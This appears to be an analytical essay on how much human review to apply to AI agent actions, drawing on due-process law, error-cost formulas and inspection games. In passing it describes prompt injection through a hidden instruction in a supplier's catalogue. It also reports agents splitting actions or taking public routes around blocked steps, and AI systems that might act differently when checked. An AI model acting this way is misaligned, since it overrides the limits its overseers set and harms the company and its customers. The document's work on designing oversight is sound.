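The ranking assumes the reviewer's two-hundredth review is as good as the first. In Anthropic's experiment, people's catch rate fell from about 17% to 5% over a session, so besides taking time, each review may make the next one worse.

In Turan's simulation, the reviewer tires after a set number of reviews, called the capacity. Up to that point, the reviewer catches every dangerous action. Each further review lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25, the safest policy escalated 64% of the 125 actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% when every action was escalated. With a capacity of 50, the safest policy escalated 72% and let 22% of the dangerous actions through, compared with 39% when every action was escalated.

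The 64% to 72% range depends on both the assumed fatigue curve and an unusual set of actions. By Turan's labels, 83 of the 125 actions (66%) were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. If only 1% or 2% of an agent's actions were wrong, the safest share to escalate would probably be much lower.

In this model, escalating everything is harmful only because the reviewer can't choose the order. If the reviewer started with the most dangerous actions, the extra safe ones would come at the end of the day and wouldn't affect the important reviews. If the company's reviewer catches 50% of errors in the first 100 reviews of the day and 25% in the next 100, starting with the destructive operations would prevent $6,300 of loss, while leaving them until last would prevent $3,900. The reviewer can't always choose the order, because an agent often needs an answer before it can continue, but a deletion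 that can wait should be left until the next morning, when the reviewer will catch more errors.

Turan's study also shows how much p depends on who is judging. Language models played three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, and labelled the same 125 actions. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The pragmatic reviewer considered 87 actions safe, and the cautious one 45. People might disagree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a company can't give p a single value until it decides whose standard applies.

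### Errors that spread

In the cases so far, each wrong action did its harm separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a purchasing agent that reads a supplier's catalogue page containing a hidden instruction to treat a rival's quotes as unavailable. The agent then places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review, whereas a clerk who misread the page would have made one bad order.

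Even light sampling could stop such a series early. If someone had checked one order in ten on the day the agent placed it, and recognised the overcharge in half of those checks, each order would have had a 5% chance of ending the series. The agent would have placed 17 overpriced orders on average instead of 40. The first few reviews in a run of similar actions are therefore worth more than one would estimate from the harm of a single action.

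The book also has a formula for how much to leave unreviewed when errors spread. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of a review, and h the expected harm of an unreviewed action (p × H) when all the others are reviewed. As more actions go unreviewed, each becomes more harmful, at a rate β. The average cost per action is

T(a) = c(1 − a) + h × a × (1 + βa).

Leaving slightly more actions unreviewed saves c for each one but adds h × (1 + 2βa) of harm. The 2 appears because an unreviewed action is more exposed to other errors and also makes other unreviewed actions more harmful. The best share is where the saving equals the added harm:

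a* = (c − h) / (2βh).

If h is greater than c, the company should review everything. If the formula gives more than 1, it should review nothing.

Suppose a review costs $1, the harm is 30 cents and β is 1.5. By the formula, the best share of actions to leave unreviewed is then 78%. (The book describes this harm as a third of the review cost, but an exact third would give 67%.) Leaving 78% unreviewed costs 72.8 cents per action, only 2.2 cents less than the 75 cents it costs to review nothing.

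If reviewers catch only half of the errors, and the errors they miss spread as unreviewed ones do, reviewing nothing is the cheapest policy in this example. According to the book, nobody has estimated these quantities for a real system, so a company can't yet use the model to choose what share to review.

### Reading some low-ranked actions at random

A company that reviews only destructive operations and configuration changes doesn't learn how often its messages contain errors. Suppose a software update raises the probability of an error in a message from 1% to 10%. The expected loss from messages rises from $1,600 to $16,000 a day, and reading one is now worth as much per minute as reading a configuration change. But messages stay at the same place in the ranking, because nobody reads them and the 1% estimate goes uncorrected.

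The reviewer could set aside 24 minutes a day to read 12 messages chosen at random. This would leave 12 configuration changes unreviewed, at a net cost of $108 a day. The reviewer would find a wrong message about once every 17 working days at the old error rate, and about three in a working week at the new one. Finding three in a week would be very unlikely if the error rate had not changed.

Even if every edit were wrong, reading them would prevent only $1.25 of loss a minute, so no error rate would rank them above configuration changes. They would rank higher only if a wrong edit did far more than $5 of harm. The reviewer should therefore read only a few edits, but find out how much harm the wrong ones did.

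These actions must come from a random sample of each kind. A reviewer who reads only the most suspicious messages will find a high error rate that is a poor guide to the rest. SSA runs separate random reviews to measure how accurate each state is. In 1993 these covered 1.4% of initial decisions, according to GAO. The random reviews also made better targeting possible, because GAO could use 30,275 awards from them to work out which kinds of case were most prone to error. The risk model in the SNAP simulation was also trained on random audits.

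SSA uses statistical profiles to choose which disability recipients to check for continued disability, and it has been less willing to sample the people those profiles leave out. In 1996, GAO's *Social Security Disability* recommended reviewing a random sample of them. SSA disagreed because it considered its profiles effective at finding the cases with the most potential for savings. To test that belief, it would have had to review some of the people left out.

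## Fixed categories of action or case-by-case calculation

A company whose agents take 10,000 actions a day can't have people calculate the value of reviewing each one. If someone spent a minute estimating how likely each action is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do, the estimates would take 21 people a full working day. Software can estimate faster, but agents' estimates of their own success have often been far too high. Most organisations therefore sort actions into categories in advance and give each category one level of review. This costs much less, but the level will be wrong for some actions.

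American courts set procedure by category too. In Mathews v. Eldridge, the U.S. Supreme Court called due process "flexible", but it adapted the procedure to the type of benefit, not to each recipient. Eldridge's hardship therefore did not entitle him to an earlier hearing.

Illinois once classed parking violations as crimes, so drivers who contested a ticket got the usual safeguards of a criminal case. In Van Harken, Posner criticised that system for "mindlessly assimilating a parking ticket to an indictment for murder". He accepted Chicago's cheaper procedure partly because hearing officers could still summon the police officer in an unusual case. But he said a state could not reclassify murder as a civil violation and then execute people without the protections of a criminal trial, because the punishment would be just as severe. Similarly, calling a deletion a "clean-up" should not move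 it into a category with lighter review.

### When a rule is worth writing

Kaplow (1992) compared the costs of legal rules and standards in *Rules Versus Standards*. Lawmakers settle the content of a rule, such as a speed limit, in advance. A judge settles what a standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, required after someone has acted. Rules usually cost more to create, but standards cost more each time someone interprets or applies them. Rules are therefore the better choice when the same situation comes up often.

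Suppose a category costs F to write and almost nothing to apply. Assessing an action individually costs s, and using the category instead loses an average of m per action because it fits some of them badly. The category is cheaper over n actions if

n × (s − m) > F.

If a category for messages costs $600 to write and loses 25 cents per message because it fits imperfectly, and assessing a message individually costs $1, the category is cheaper after 800 messages. The company's agents send that many in a day. But if a category for destructive operations lost $5 per action, individual assessment at $1 would be cheaper however many operations there were.

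Kaplow also separated the question of when lawmakers settle a law's content from the question of how detailed the law is. A company whose categories are too crude can make them more detailed in advance, without assessing every action individually. For example, it could require approval for payments over $500 to any account added in the past week.

### Who sets the categories

AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, publishes advice for companies that build agents. Its *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* sorts actions into three tiers by impact and reversibility. "Autonomous" actions run freely, "notify" actions run but alert an operator, and "approve" actions wait for a person's approval. The company writes the tiers into policies that software enforces before the agent can act.

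AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* instead bases its baseline on the type of operation. Reading needs no approval, a low-risk change needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need stricter approval. This conflicts with the three tiers on small, reversible changes. The company's 9,000 daily edits would run freely under the tiers, but AWS's baseline would require approval for all 10,000 actions because they all change something, and the company would need 42 reviewers. That would bring back the rubber-stamping AWS wants to prevent, though AWS does advise customers to look for signs of fatigue and adjust the thresholds.

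AI researchers, companies and government institutes met in Singapore in May 2026 and worked out ten principles for managing agents. For human oversight, they recommended that people make decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Whoever deploys the agent chooses the forms of review.

Claude Code's auto mode has "hard denies", actions that Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve, such as sending a company's code or secrets outside the company. Organisations can add their own hard denies, which apply even when a user asks for the action. A user who still wants to send the code has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

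In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft code of conduct intended to guide the development of its models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft, on which Microsoft asked for feedback, bans certain actions (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*). It also requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*).

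Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and override their output. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its use, so the category usually includes software that screens job applicants but not a wholesaler's email agent. The article does not generally require a person to approve each action, but when an AI system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as a face, two people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

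These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and to August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products.

| Scheme | What triggers review or a ban | Who can change it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's guidance | Impact and reversibility, or type of operation | The customer | Advice, which the customer's software can enforce |
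| Singapore principle | Risk, reversibility and sensitivity | Whoever builds or deploys the agent | Voluntary |
| Claude Code's hard denies | Sending code or secrets outside, plus an organisation's own rules | Anthropic, and organisations that add rules | Enforced by software in auto mode |
| Microsoft's draft code | A list of banned actions | Microsoft | Draft |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Use of AI for a high-risk purpose | EU lawmakers | Law, but not yet applicable |

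Only Article 14 will be legally binding on companies in general, and it leaves most decisions about individual actions to them. Until it takes effect, a company that wants to enforce a category has to build it into software that the agent can't change.

### Where categories fail

A category based only on the command puts test and live systems under the same rule. Suppose a company's agent deletes 200 test tables and two live ones each week, and 1% of deletions are wrong. A wrong deletion costs $20 on the test system and $20,000 on the live one. If a review costs $6.49, including the cost of false alarms, and catches half of the errors, it prevents an expected loss of 10 cents for a test table and $100 for a live one. Reviewing every deletion would lose the company $1,278 a week on test tables and save it $187 on live ones. If the company had to apply one rule to all deletions, the cheapest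 would be to review none of them.

The company can fix this by adding the target of the deletion to the rule. Claude Code's classifier now makes a similar distinction by checking whether the destination is public, private or trusted before an agent uploads code with Git. Anthropic explains that the same command can be routine or can leak secrets, depending on the destination.

The rule should depend on what the action can reach, not on where the agent is working. The agent that deleted PocketOS's live data was working in a test environment, so a rule that exempted test work would have allowed the deletion. If the rule had instead required approval for any deletion using a credential with access to live data, a person would have had to approve it first.

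Small steps can also add up to a large one. Suppose a company requires approval for deleting more than 1,000 customer records at once, and an agent deletes 40,000 in batches of 500 to avoid overloading the database. None of the 80 batches reaches a reviewer. In an incident Anthropic describes, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 pods, the units in which cloud software runs, and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of processors. A rule that checked each process separately could have missed the danger, but the classifier flagged the commands before they ran.

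The company can fix its rule by requiring a person to approve any deletion that would bring the total for the past 24 hours above 1,000 records. The third batch would then have to wait, and the agent could delete at most 1,000 records without review instead of 40,000. The 24-hour window should be rolling, because a total that resets at midnight would allow 1,000 deletions just before midnight and another 1,000 just after. The total should also include deletions by every agent on the job, since an agent may hand parts of its work to others. A monthly limit would also catch an agent that deletes 900 records every day.

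If a limit is set at the amount where review becomes worthwhile, it hardly matters whether an ordinary payment falls just above or just below it. Suppose 2% of payments are wrong, an error loses the whole payment, and a reviewer who costs $5 catches half of the errors. Ignoring false alarms, review is worthwhile for payments above $500. Reviewing a $499 payment would cost $5 and prevent $4.99 of expected loss.

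It matters much more when people know the limit and want to avoid review. If dishonest suppliers send invoices for $495, perhaps 20% of payments between $450 and $500 will be wrong. Reviewing a $495 payment would then prevent $49.50 of expected loss, almost ten times the cost of the review. Kaplow saw an advantage in rules because people can more easily learn them in advance and act accordingly, but here that helps the dishonest supplier.

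An agent may also split a $900 purchase into two payments of $450 because the first attempt was blocked. When a report failed to upload to an internal drive at Anthropic, Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Microsoft's draft rule against workarounds covers this behaviour, but a company still needs a check that works when the model breaks the rule.

Adding up payments to the same supplier would catch the split purchase. American banks similarly must add up a customer's cash transactions each day and report totals over $10,000, and it is a crime to split a transaction to avoid the report. For single invoices just under the limit, the company could review a random one in ten. If 20% were wrong, the reviewer would catch about one for every 100 such payments. The company could also compare the number of payments just below the limit with the number just above it, since a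 large excess below would be suspicious.

No list of repairs will cover every case, so reviewers also need something like the Chicago hearing officers' power to summon a witness. A person or an automated check could send any action for review, whatever its category, but should not be able to reduce the review that category requires. AWS warns that a language model exposed to the same untrusted content as the agent should not be the authority on risk, because an attacker's text could lead it to rate a dangerous request as safe. If the model can only add review, such an attack can at worst leave the action at its category's usual level.

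### Relaxing review as a record builds up

An agent's good record may justify moving some of its actions to a category that requires less review. The group in Singapore recommended that developers use performance data to decide when to relax approval, rather than give agents autonomy by default. They did not specify how good the record must be.

Many users relax review without any such test. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. In June 2026, the share who had written their own rule allowing some shell commands was growing by about one percentage point a week.

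AWS calls a standing approval a "persistent trust grant" and recommends limiting each one to a specific command, form of input or resource. It also says that grants should be auditable and revocable, and that riskier operations should either be ineligible or need fresh approval at set intervals. AWS says never to issue a grant that covers every future operation of one type, because that removes human oversight from the whole type. Claude Code's auto mode similarly ignores users' rules that are broad enough to let an agent run any code, and restores them when the user leaves auto mode.

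The record an agent needs depends on the break-even error rate. For the emails that cost $400 when wrong, review was worthwhile if more than about 3.2% were wrong. By the rule of three, 93 checked emails with no errors would show that the rate is probably lower, provided that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only a share d, the number of apparently clean emails needed is about

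3 / (d × p),

where p is the break-even rate. That is 186 emails for a checker who catches half of the errors, and nearly 700 for one who catches 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did with dangerous commands. A hundred quick approvals are therefore weak evidence that an agent can work unreviewed.

Requiring a perfect record can be too strict. If an agent gets 2% of emails wrong, review costs more than it saves, but the agent has only a 15% chance of getting 93 in a row right. A larger audit that tolerates some errors is fairer. If a careful auditor checks 1,000 emails and finds 20 wrong, the company can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3%. At $5 an email, this audit costs $5,000. Dropping review then saves about $2.47 an email, so the audit pays for itself after roughly 2,000 emails. The live database deletions should stay in the category that needs approval, because collecting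 enough evidence on them would take decades.

An agent that has earned lighter review for emails to existing customers should not get it for payments or emails to strangers on the strength of that record, and the company should reconsider the lighter review after any change of model or tools.

If the company relaxes review but keeps sampling, it will be slow to notice a rise in the error rate. Suppose the agent sends 100 emails a day, a reviewer who catches half of the errors reads ten of them, and an update raises the error rate from 2% to 5%. The reviewer will find the first error after about four days on average. By then, the agent will have written about 20 wrong emails. Full review would have stopped about ten of these, preventing $4,000 of harm at a cost of about $2,600. The delay therefore costs the company about $1,400, which it can afford for emails, but it could not afford the same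 delay for database deletions.

Even at the old error rate, reviewers would find an error in the sample about every ten working days. If the company restored full review after every error, it would keep paying for review that it had already calculated to be wasteful. It should instead decide in advance how many errors in a given period would justify restoring full review, and which kinds are serious enough that a single error would.

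## Where the comparison with court procedure fails

The review rule takes its structure from disputes over benefits, licences and parking fines. In those disputes, courts could assume that someone who had lost something was ready to argue about it, and that a later hearing could often return the money. The deployer of an AI agent, meaning the company or person who puts it to work, can't rely on either assumption, or on several less obvious ones.

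### When nobody affected will object

People who contest a decision do much of the reviewer's work, because they know the facts and want someone to find the error. Suppose an online shop's agent refuses 1,000 refund claims a month and 50 of the refusals are wrong, mostly because the parcel never arrived. If a clerk rechecked every refusal at $5 each and caught half of the errors, the shop would spend $5,000 to correct 25. If the shop instead gave a reason for each refusal and invited a reply, perhaps 60% of the wrongly refused customers would answer, along with 10% of the others. The clerk would then read 125 replies for $625 and could correct up to 30 errors. But if only 7% of the wrongly refused customers replied, as with Chicago's wrong parking tickets, the clerk would hear about only three or four errors.

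Many agent actions affect nobody who would object. If an agent pays a supplier twice, the supplier may notice but has little reason to mention it. The same problem arose in Colorado, where a state computer system overpaid more than $10 million in food stamps. The lawsuit came from the federal government (Citron, 2008, *Technological Due Process*).

Other people don't know why a decision went against them. In Citron's example, a woman stays with her sister for two weeks and then sleeps on the street. Colorado's system classifies her as not homeless, which reduces her food stamps. A caseworker may have misunderstood her account, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who has stayed with relatives. She can't tell which, because the system keeps no record of the rules it applied.

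Even someone who objects may have no reason to challenge the faulty part of a system. Engstrom and Ho (2020), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State*, describe a Social Security tool that picks easy disability claims for early approval. The people it picks have nothing to complain about. Those it wrongly passes over wait longer, but if they are later refused benefits, they will contest the refusal, not the tool.

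Citron proposes an audit trail that records the facts and rules behind each decision, so the agency can explain it to the person affected. She would also train hearing officers not to assume the computer is right, and require them to explain in detail why they relied on it. A company can do the same for its customers. For errors like the double payment, it has to give someone the job of objecting, such as a clerk who compares payments with deliveries.

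### When a later hearing comes too late

Back payment greatly reduced the harm that the Supreme Court had to weigh in Mathews. If Eldridge's benefits had been $1,000 a month and he had waited a year, a wrong cut-off without back payment would have cost him $12,000. With back payment, he would have lost the use of that money for six months on average, which is worth about $600 at 10% interest. An earlier hearing would therefore have been worth twenty times as much if the later one could not have restored the money. (This leaves out losses like the family's house.)

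An agent's action may allow no such correction. If a landlord's AI agent wrongly rejects an applicant for a flat and signs a lease with the next one, the flat is gone by the time the landlord discovers the mistake a week later. The landlord could have the agent wait a day before signing, so that the rejected applicant has time to object. If a day with the flat empty costs the landlord $50, 5% of rejections are wrong, a wrong one costs the applicant $3,000, and half of the wrongly rejected applicants object in time, the delay prevents $75 of harm on average, more than the $50 it costs. No delay or payment can repair the harm from an email that reveals someone's medical diagnosis to their employer, so H should include the full harm and any review has to come before the email goes out.

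A remedy that exists in law may also be hard to obtain. After Michigan's unemployment system wrongly accused people of fraud between 2013 and 2015, some of them sued in federal court. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the court would not let them sue as a group because their losses differed, which left only four plaintiffs. In 2023, an appeals court held that the agency's supervisors were immune. The state's courts took until 2022 to find that using the untested system had violated Michigan's constitution. A deployer should therefore reduce its estimate of H only for remedies that people are likely to get in time.

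### One flaw, many errors

In *Goss v. Lopez* (1975), the Supreme Court refused to require full hearings for nine students facing short suspensions. Nine hearings would have cost little, but schools would have had to hold one for every later suspension too. Citron points out that the calculation is different for software. Having an expert work out why a program made a mistake is expensive, but once a programmer corrects the program, every later case benefits at almost no extra cost. A court that considers one case at a time counts the whole cost of the expert but "only a tiny fraction" of the benefit.

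For example, a court might refuse to pay an expert $20,000 to investigate why one person lost $3,000 in benefits. But if the same flaw would cut off 100 people a month for another year, correcting it would prevent $3.6 million of harm, so the expert would be worth hiring even with a 1% chance of finding it.

Between 2004 and 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. One denied Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income limits that no law authorised. Caseworkers reviewed and finalised the system's decisions, but it still made hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. Citron attributes this partly to the caseworkers' trust in the computer. Testing the rules before anyone used them would probably have helped much more than adding caseworkers.

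The same reasoning can reverse a company's decision about how much review to buy. In the earlier example of 800 messages a day, another hour of reading cost $60 and prevented only $30 of loss. But suppose one faulty instruction, which leaves out the delivery charge for overseas customers, causes half of the eight wrong messages a day. A reviewer would need about 13 hours to catch one of these, at a cost of $800. If an engineer then spent $2,000 tracing and correcting the instruction, the company would save $800 a day and recover the full $2,800 in less than four days. A reviewer who corrects the message without reporting the cause saves only $200. After the engineer's fix, messages would contain half as many errors, so reading them would be worth half as much.

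Ho and colleagues argue that agencies should evaluate whole systems, because appeals by individuals probably do little to make a system more accurate. They also argue that nobody can apply the Mathews test meaningfully without measured error rates. They use the US tax agency's telephone helpline as a model for this kind of evaluation. Auditors began making test calls in the 1970s, and the agency later built its own testing system, which is still running. In 1989, the agency tried out software that told staff which questions to ask callers. Early results suggested a 21% improvement in accuracy, but auditors found that the agency had not checked whether staff used the software properly, or at all. The government's budget office refused further funding until the agency did more testing. A company could make the same mistake by testing an AI agent without the people who work with it.

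Engstrom and Ho propose that people handle a random set of cases without the software and that the agency compare the results. At the online shop, staff would decide 50 randomly chosen refund claims a month before seeing the agent's answers. This would show how often the agent and the staff disagree, and reviewing those cases would show which was right. It would miss errors that both make, and staff who have worked with the agent for years may have learned to look only for the problems it flags. Engstrom and Ho therefore recommend including people who did the work before the software arrived.

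In the short essay *The red flag for AI?*, Palmer (2026), a cyber security official, proposes controlling repeated errors mainly with testing, live monitoring and "circuit breakers" that halt a misbehaving system. Palmer would keep advance human review for a small class of decisions that seriously affect someone. This approach seems right for errors that share a cause, but it does much less for one-off errors, such as sending a message to someone who has the same surname as the intended recipient.

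Case review is also needed while a fix is pending. Newspapers reported Colorado's rule on cancer patients in May 2005, but programmers did not correct it until March 2007. Meanwhile, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get the right answers from the system, and officials published 5,943 pages of instructions for working around its faults. A language model may have no single line of code to correct. An engineer can change the agent's instructions, but the change may cause new errors elsewhere, and those will also repeat.

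In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) proposes that agencies keep a file on each AI system, recording its purpose, test results and every change to it. An update that significantly alters the system's decisions would require notice and an explanation. Caputo also warns that when a court finds a flaw, cancelling every decision the system has made could leave millions of people in limbo, including many whom the flaw never affected. A company has a similar problem if it finds a faulty instruction after 100,000 messages. Rereading them all at $2 each would cost $200,000, but a log of the instructions behind each message would reduce the number to reread.

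When many companies use the same model, each may see a flaw only once and dismiss it as bad luck. Htin would require deployers to report serious failures and near misses to a central database, as drug companies report side effects. One company's report could then prompt the developer to fix the model for everyone.

### When errors move to where nobody looks

The review rule treats the error probability p as a fact about the agent, which is reasonable when errors are accidents. But if someone is causing errors on purpose, p depends on how much review the company does.

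Suppose a dishonest supplier can inflate an invoice by $400 but would lose a contract worth $1,600 if caught. A check costs the company $5 and catches half of the inflated invoices. If the company checks every invoice, cheating doesn't pay, so the supplier stays honest. The checks then find nothing, so under the review rule the company should stop checking. But then the supplier can safely inflate every invoice, so the company should check them all again.

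Game theorists call this an inspection game. One side decides whether to break a rule, the other decides whether to check, and each one's best choice depends on what the other does. The way out is to check a random share of invoices. If the company checks a share a, the chance of catching an inflated invoice is a × d. Cheating stops paying when

a = G / (d × (G + L)),

where G is what the cheat gains if nobody notices and L is what they lose if caught. Here, that is 400 / (0.5 × 2,000), or 40%.

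A company that reliably checks slightly more than 40% of invoices spends about $2 per invoice and suffers no fraud. If its managers instead decide each day whether checking seems worthwhile, the theory predicts that the supplier will inflate 2.5% of invoices, just enough for a check to prevent $5 of loss on average. Losses and checks would then cost the company $10 per invoice. Reliable checking therefore saves $8 per invoice, even though the checks never find fraud. If a manager cancelled them because of the clean record, the fraud would return.

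The company also has to choose which invoices to check unpredictably. Checking everything that arrives on Monday and Tuesday would cover 40% of the week's invoices, but the supplier could send the inflated ones on Wednesday. The more the supplier could gain, the more invoices the company would need to check, from about 12% for a gain of $100 to all of them for a gain of $1,600.

Tax authorities have long had this problem. Engstrom and Ho explain that when the authorities begin to pursue one kind of illegal tax shelter, taxpayers and their advisers invent others, which software detects only if they resemble the old ones. Large firms may also work out how an agency's software selects its targets, and so avoid being selected more easily than small firms. Targeted checks can mislead the agency too. If police patrol where they have made the most arrests, they will make more arrests there, even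 if crime is no more common than elsewhere. The US tax agency has historically used random audits to get data that its own targeting has not distorted.

Random checks deter only people who have something to lose. An anonymous attacker who hides instructions in a web page loses nothing when a reviewer catches the attempt. With L at zero and a catch rate of 50%, the formula gives a share of 200%, so no amount of checking would make the attack unprofitable. Randomness still prevents the attacker from aiming at a known gap, but the company also needs to limit what a successful attack could achieve, for instance by narrowing the agent's permissions.

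If an AI system might behave differently when it detects that it is being checked, some checks should look just like ordinary work.

A company can spend most of its review time on the actions with the highest expected loss and reserve some for random checks in every category that an outsider could exploit. A court has less freedom to do this, because it would be hard to justify using a lottery to give one welfare recipient a hearing and refuse one to another with an identical case.

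### When someone else bears the loss

In the earlier deletion example, a wrong deletion cost $20,000 and the best review length was 25 minutes. Suppose the company bears only $3,000 of this loss and its customers bear the other $17,000. Each five minutes of review still costs $5 and catches half of the remaining errors.

| Five minutes of review | Loss prevented for the company | Loss prevented for everyone |
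|---|---|---|
| First | $15.00 | $100.00 |
| Second | $7.50 | $50.00 |
| Third | $3.75 | $25.00 |
| Fourth | $1.88 | $12.50 |
| Fifth | $0.94 | $6.25 |
| Sixth | $0.47 | $3.13 |

A company that counts only its own losses will stop reviewing after 10 minutes. The next 15 minutes would cost it $15 and prevent $43.75 of harm, nearly all of it to customers.

Strict liability can close this gap by making the company pay for the harm its agent causes, however careful the company was. The company then bears the full $20,000 and has reason to review for 25 minutes. The court needs to know only the size of the loss, not the error probability or the catch rate. But if customers recover only a third of their losses, because claiming is too much trouble or they can't prove what happened, the company will stop reviewing after 20 minutes.

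Under negligence, the company pays compensation only if it took less care than it should have. If a court required 25 minutes of review, stopping after ten would cost the company about $60 per deletion on average, including compensation, while the full 25 minutes would cost about $26. Without liability, the ten-minute review would cost it only $17.50. Negligence therefore also gives the company reason to do the full review, but the court has to decide how much review was enough and whether the company did it.

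Htin prefers negligence, arguing that strict liability would discourage innovation and could stifle open-source development. To make the standard of care clearer, Htin would have courts treat compliance with a recognised safety standard as evidence of reasonable care. Compliance would be easier to verify than a reviewer's attention, but a company could comply and still review too little. Strict liability seems better suited to a company that runs agents on its customers' data, since it can estimate its error rate far better than a court can, though neither rule works well against a firm that can't pay damages.

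Liability also has to fall on whoever can change the system. After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the company settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the safety driver with negligent homicide. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for a person who, like the driver, takes the blame for a badly designed system. A reviewer in that position has a strong reason to block sound actions, and the company has little reason to give reviewers more time.

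An insurer can restore a company's incentive to review actions by rewarding it for doing so. In the earlier example of a company insured against a database exposure, reviewing an action cost the company $1.50 but saved it only 35 cents, while saving the insurer $1.90. If the insurer passed on its saving as a lower premium, the company would save $2.25 per review, more than the review cost. The insurer would need some way to check that the reviews took place.

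### The case for keeping the legal test

Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, are more optimistic about applying the legal test to automated decisions. They argue that a system that makes fewer errors than officials and costs less would probably pass the Mathews test easily, and that due process might one day even require governments to use such systems. They think automated systems should be compared with human officials, who get tired, hold biases and disagree with one another. Although a shared algorithm repeats its flaws across many decisions, they suggest that correcting it may be easier than retraining a large staff, and the correction would apply to every later decision.

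In *The Spectrum of AI Integration*, Martin, Surani and colleagues (2024) take the main lesson of Mathews to be that safeguards should match the risk. They object to rules that would require the same safeguards for software that checks forms for blank answers and software that refuses benefits. They add that human decisions are a poor benchmark, since nearly half of food stamp refusals in 2022 were wrong or lacked proper notice.

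Court cases support the point that avoiding automation is not safe either. Missouri's food stamp agency kept its old process but had so few staff that applicants could hardly get the required interviews, and it then refused them for not being interviewed. A federal court ordered the agency to improve and monitored its progress. Ho and colleagues compare this with Michigan's automated fraud findings because both states violated due process. They acknowledge that testing only the AI could discourage agencies from replacing a worse human system, so they would measure the human system too.

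The Mathews factors are still the right things to estimate, and estimating them differently can handle most of the problems above. Deliberate errors are harder to fit in, because for them p changes with the amount of review.

A comparison with human officials should also consider whether errors repeat, not only how often they occur. Suppose clerks wrongly refuse 5% of eligible applicants at random, while software wrongly refuses 3%. If everyone the clerks refuse applies again and gets a different clerk, only 0.25% of eligible applicants will be wrongly refused twice. But if the software's errors all come from one faulty rule, the same 3% will be refused every time they apply. The agency could avoid this by sending second applications to a person who hasn't seen the software's answer.

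## Objections to expressing the balance in numbers

Changing the values of p, H, d and c can account for most of the differences between a court and a company. Some critics object to using such values at all. Their main objections date from the 1970s, when American lawyers argued over formulas for trials and hearings. These objections apply to some agent actions much more than others.

### What a hearing is worth when it changes nothing

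*The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication*, which Mashaw published in the year of the Mathews decision, criticised the Court for concentrating on technique instead of value. Mashaw wanted the justices to ask which values due process protects.

One such value is dignity. If an official is about to take something from a person, that person has a claim to hear the reasons and answer them, even when the answer changes nothing. But the Mathews test weighs wrong results against expense, so it gives no value to a hearing that never corrects an error.

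Suppose a warehouse's AI agent recommends dismissing 20 workers a month, and one of those recommendations is wrong. If a manager paid $60 an hour meets each worker for 45 minutes and catches half of the errors, the review costs $1,800 for each wrong dismissal prevented. The figure leaves out the other 19 workers, who also benefit from the meetings if it matters that an employer gives its reasons and listens to the reply.

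Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, made a similar point about criminal trials. The rights to a lawyer and to confront witnesses help prevent errors, but they also express respect for the accused. People also care how a wrong result came about. Lynching an innocent man, in Tribe's example, is not equivalent to mistakenly convicting him after a fair trial.

An account based on dignity still requires someone to weigh costs. Cass (1986), in *Due Process in the Administrative State*, reviews a book in which Mashaw tried to build one. Mashaw rejected the error-cost approach partly because it needs an enormous amount of information about what procedures do and what people value. But he concluded that a dignity-based approach would also require judges to balance claims to respect against each other, with no obvious way to weight them. For example, majority rule respects voters as equals, so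 a judge who overrides a law to give someone a hearing shows that person more respect but shows the voters less.

The review rule can include the value of being heard, v, as a benefit to each person:

p × d × H + v > c + (1 − p) × f × w.

Suppose a hearing costs a benefits agency $60 and prevents $40 of expected harm, and there are no false alarms. The hearing is worth holding if being heard is worth more than $20 to each claimant. Nobody can measure that value exactly, but it is much easier to decide whether it exceeds $20.

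For most agent actions, such as renaming a file or rebuilding a catalogue, v is zero because nobody needs to be heard. The objection applies when an agent refuses a benefit, dismisses a worker or closes a customer's account for suspected fraud, because the person affected might have had an answer. Solove and Matsumi (2023) argue in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A company has to identify these decisions by their effect, not by the command. For example, editing one spreadsheet cell may dismiss a worker if the cell records that they have failed probation.

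### A right to a human decision

If respect requires a human listener, the law could guarantee one regardless of the cost. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article would normally cover an AI agent that refuses someone a loan without human involvement, but not one that renames a file. As enacted, it has exceptions, such as when the person explicitly consents.

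Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, considers four grounds for such a right: accuracy across the population, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the state's duty to reason about individuals, and harm to others. Huq finds that none justifies a general right and prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision". The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* draws the lesson that people should insist on better decisions, whether humans or machines make them.

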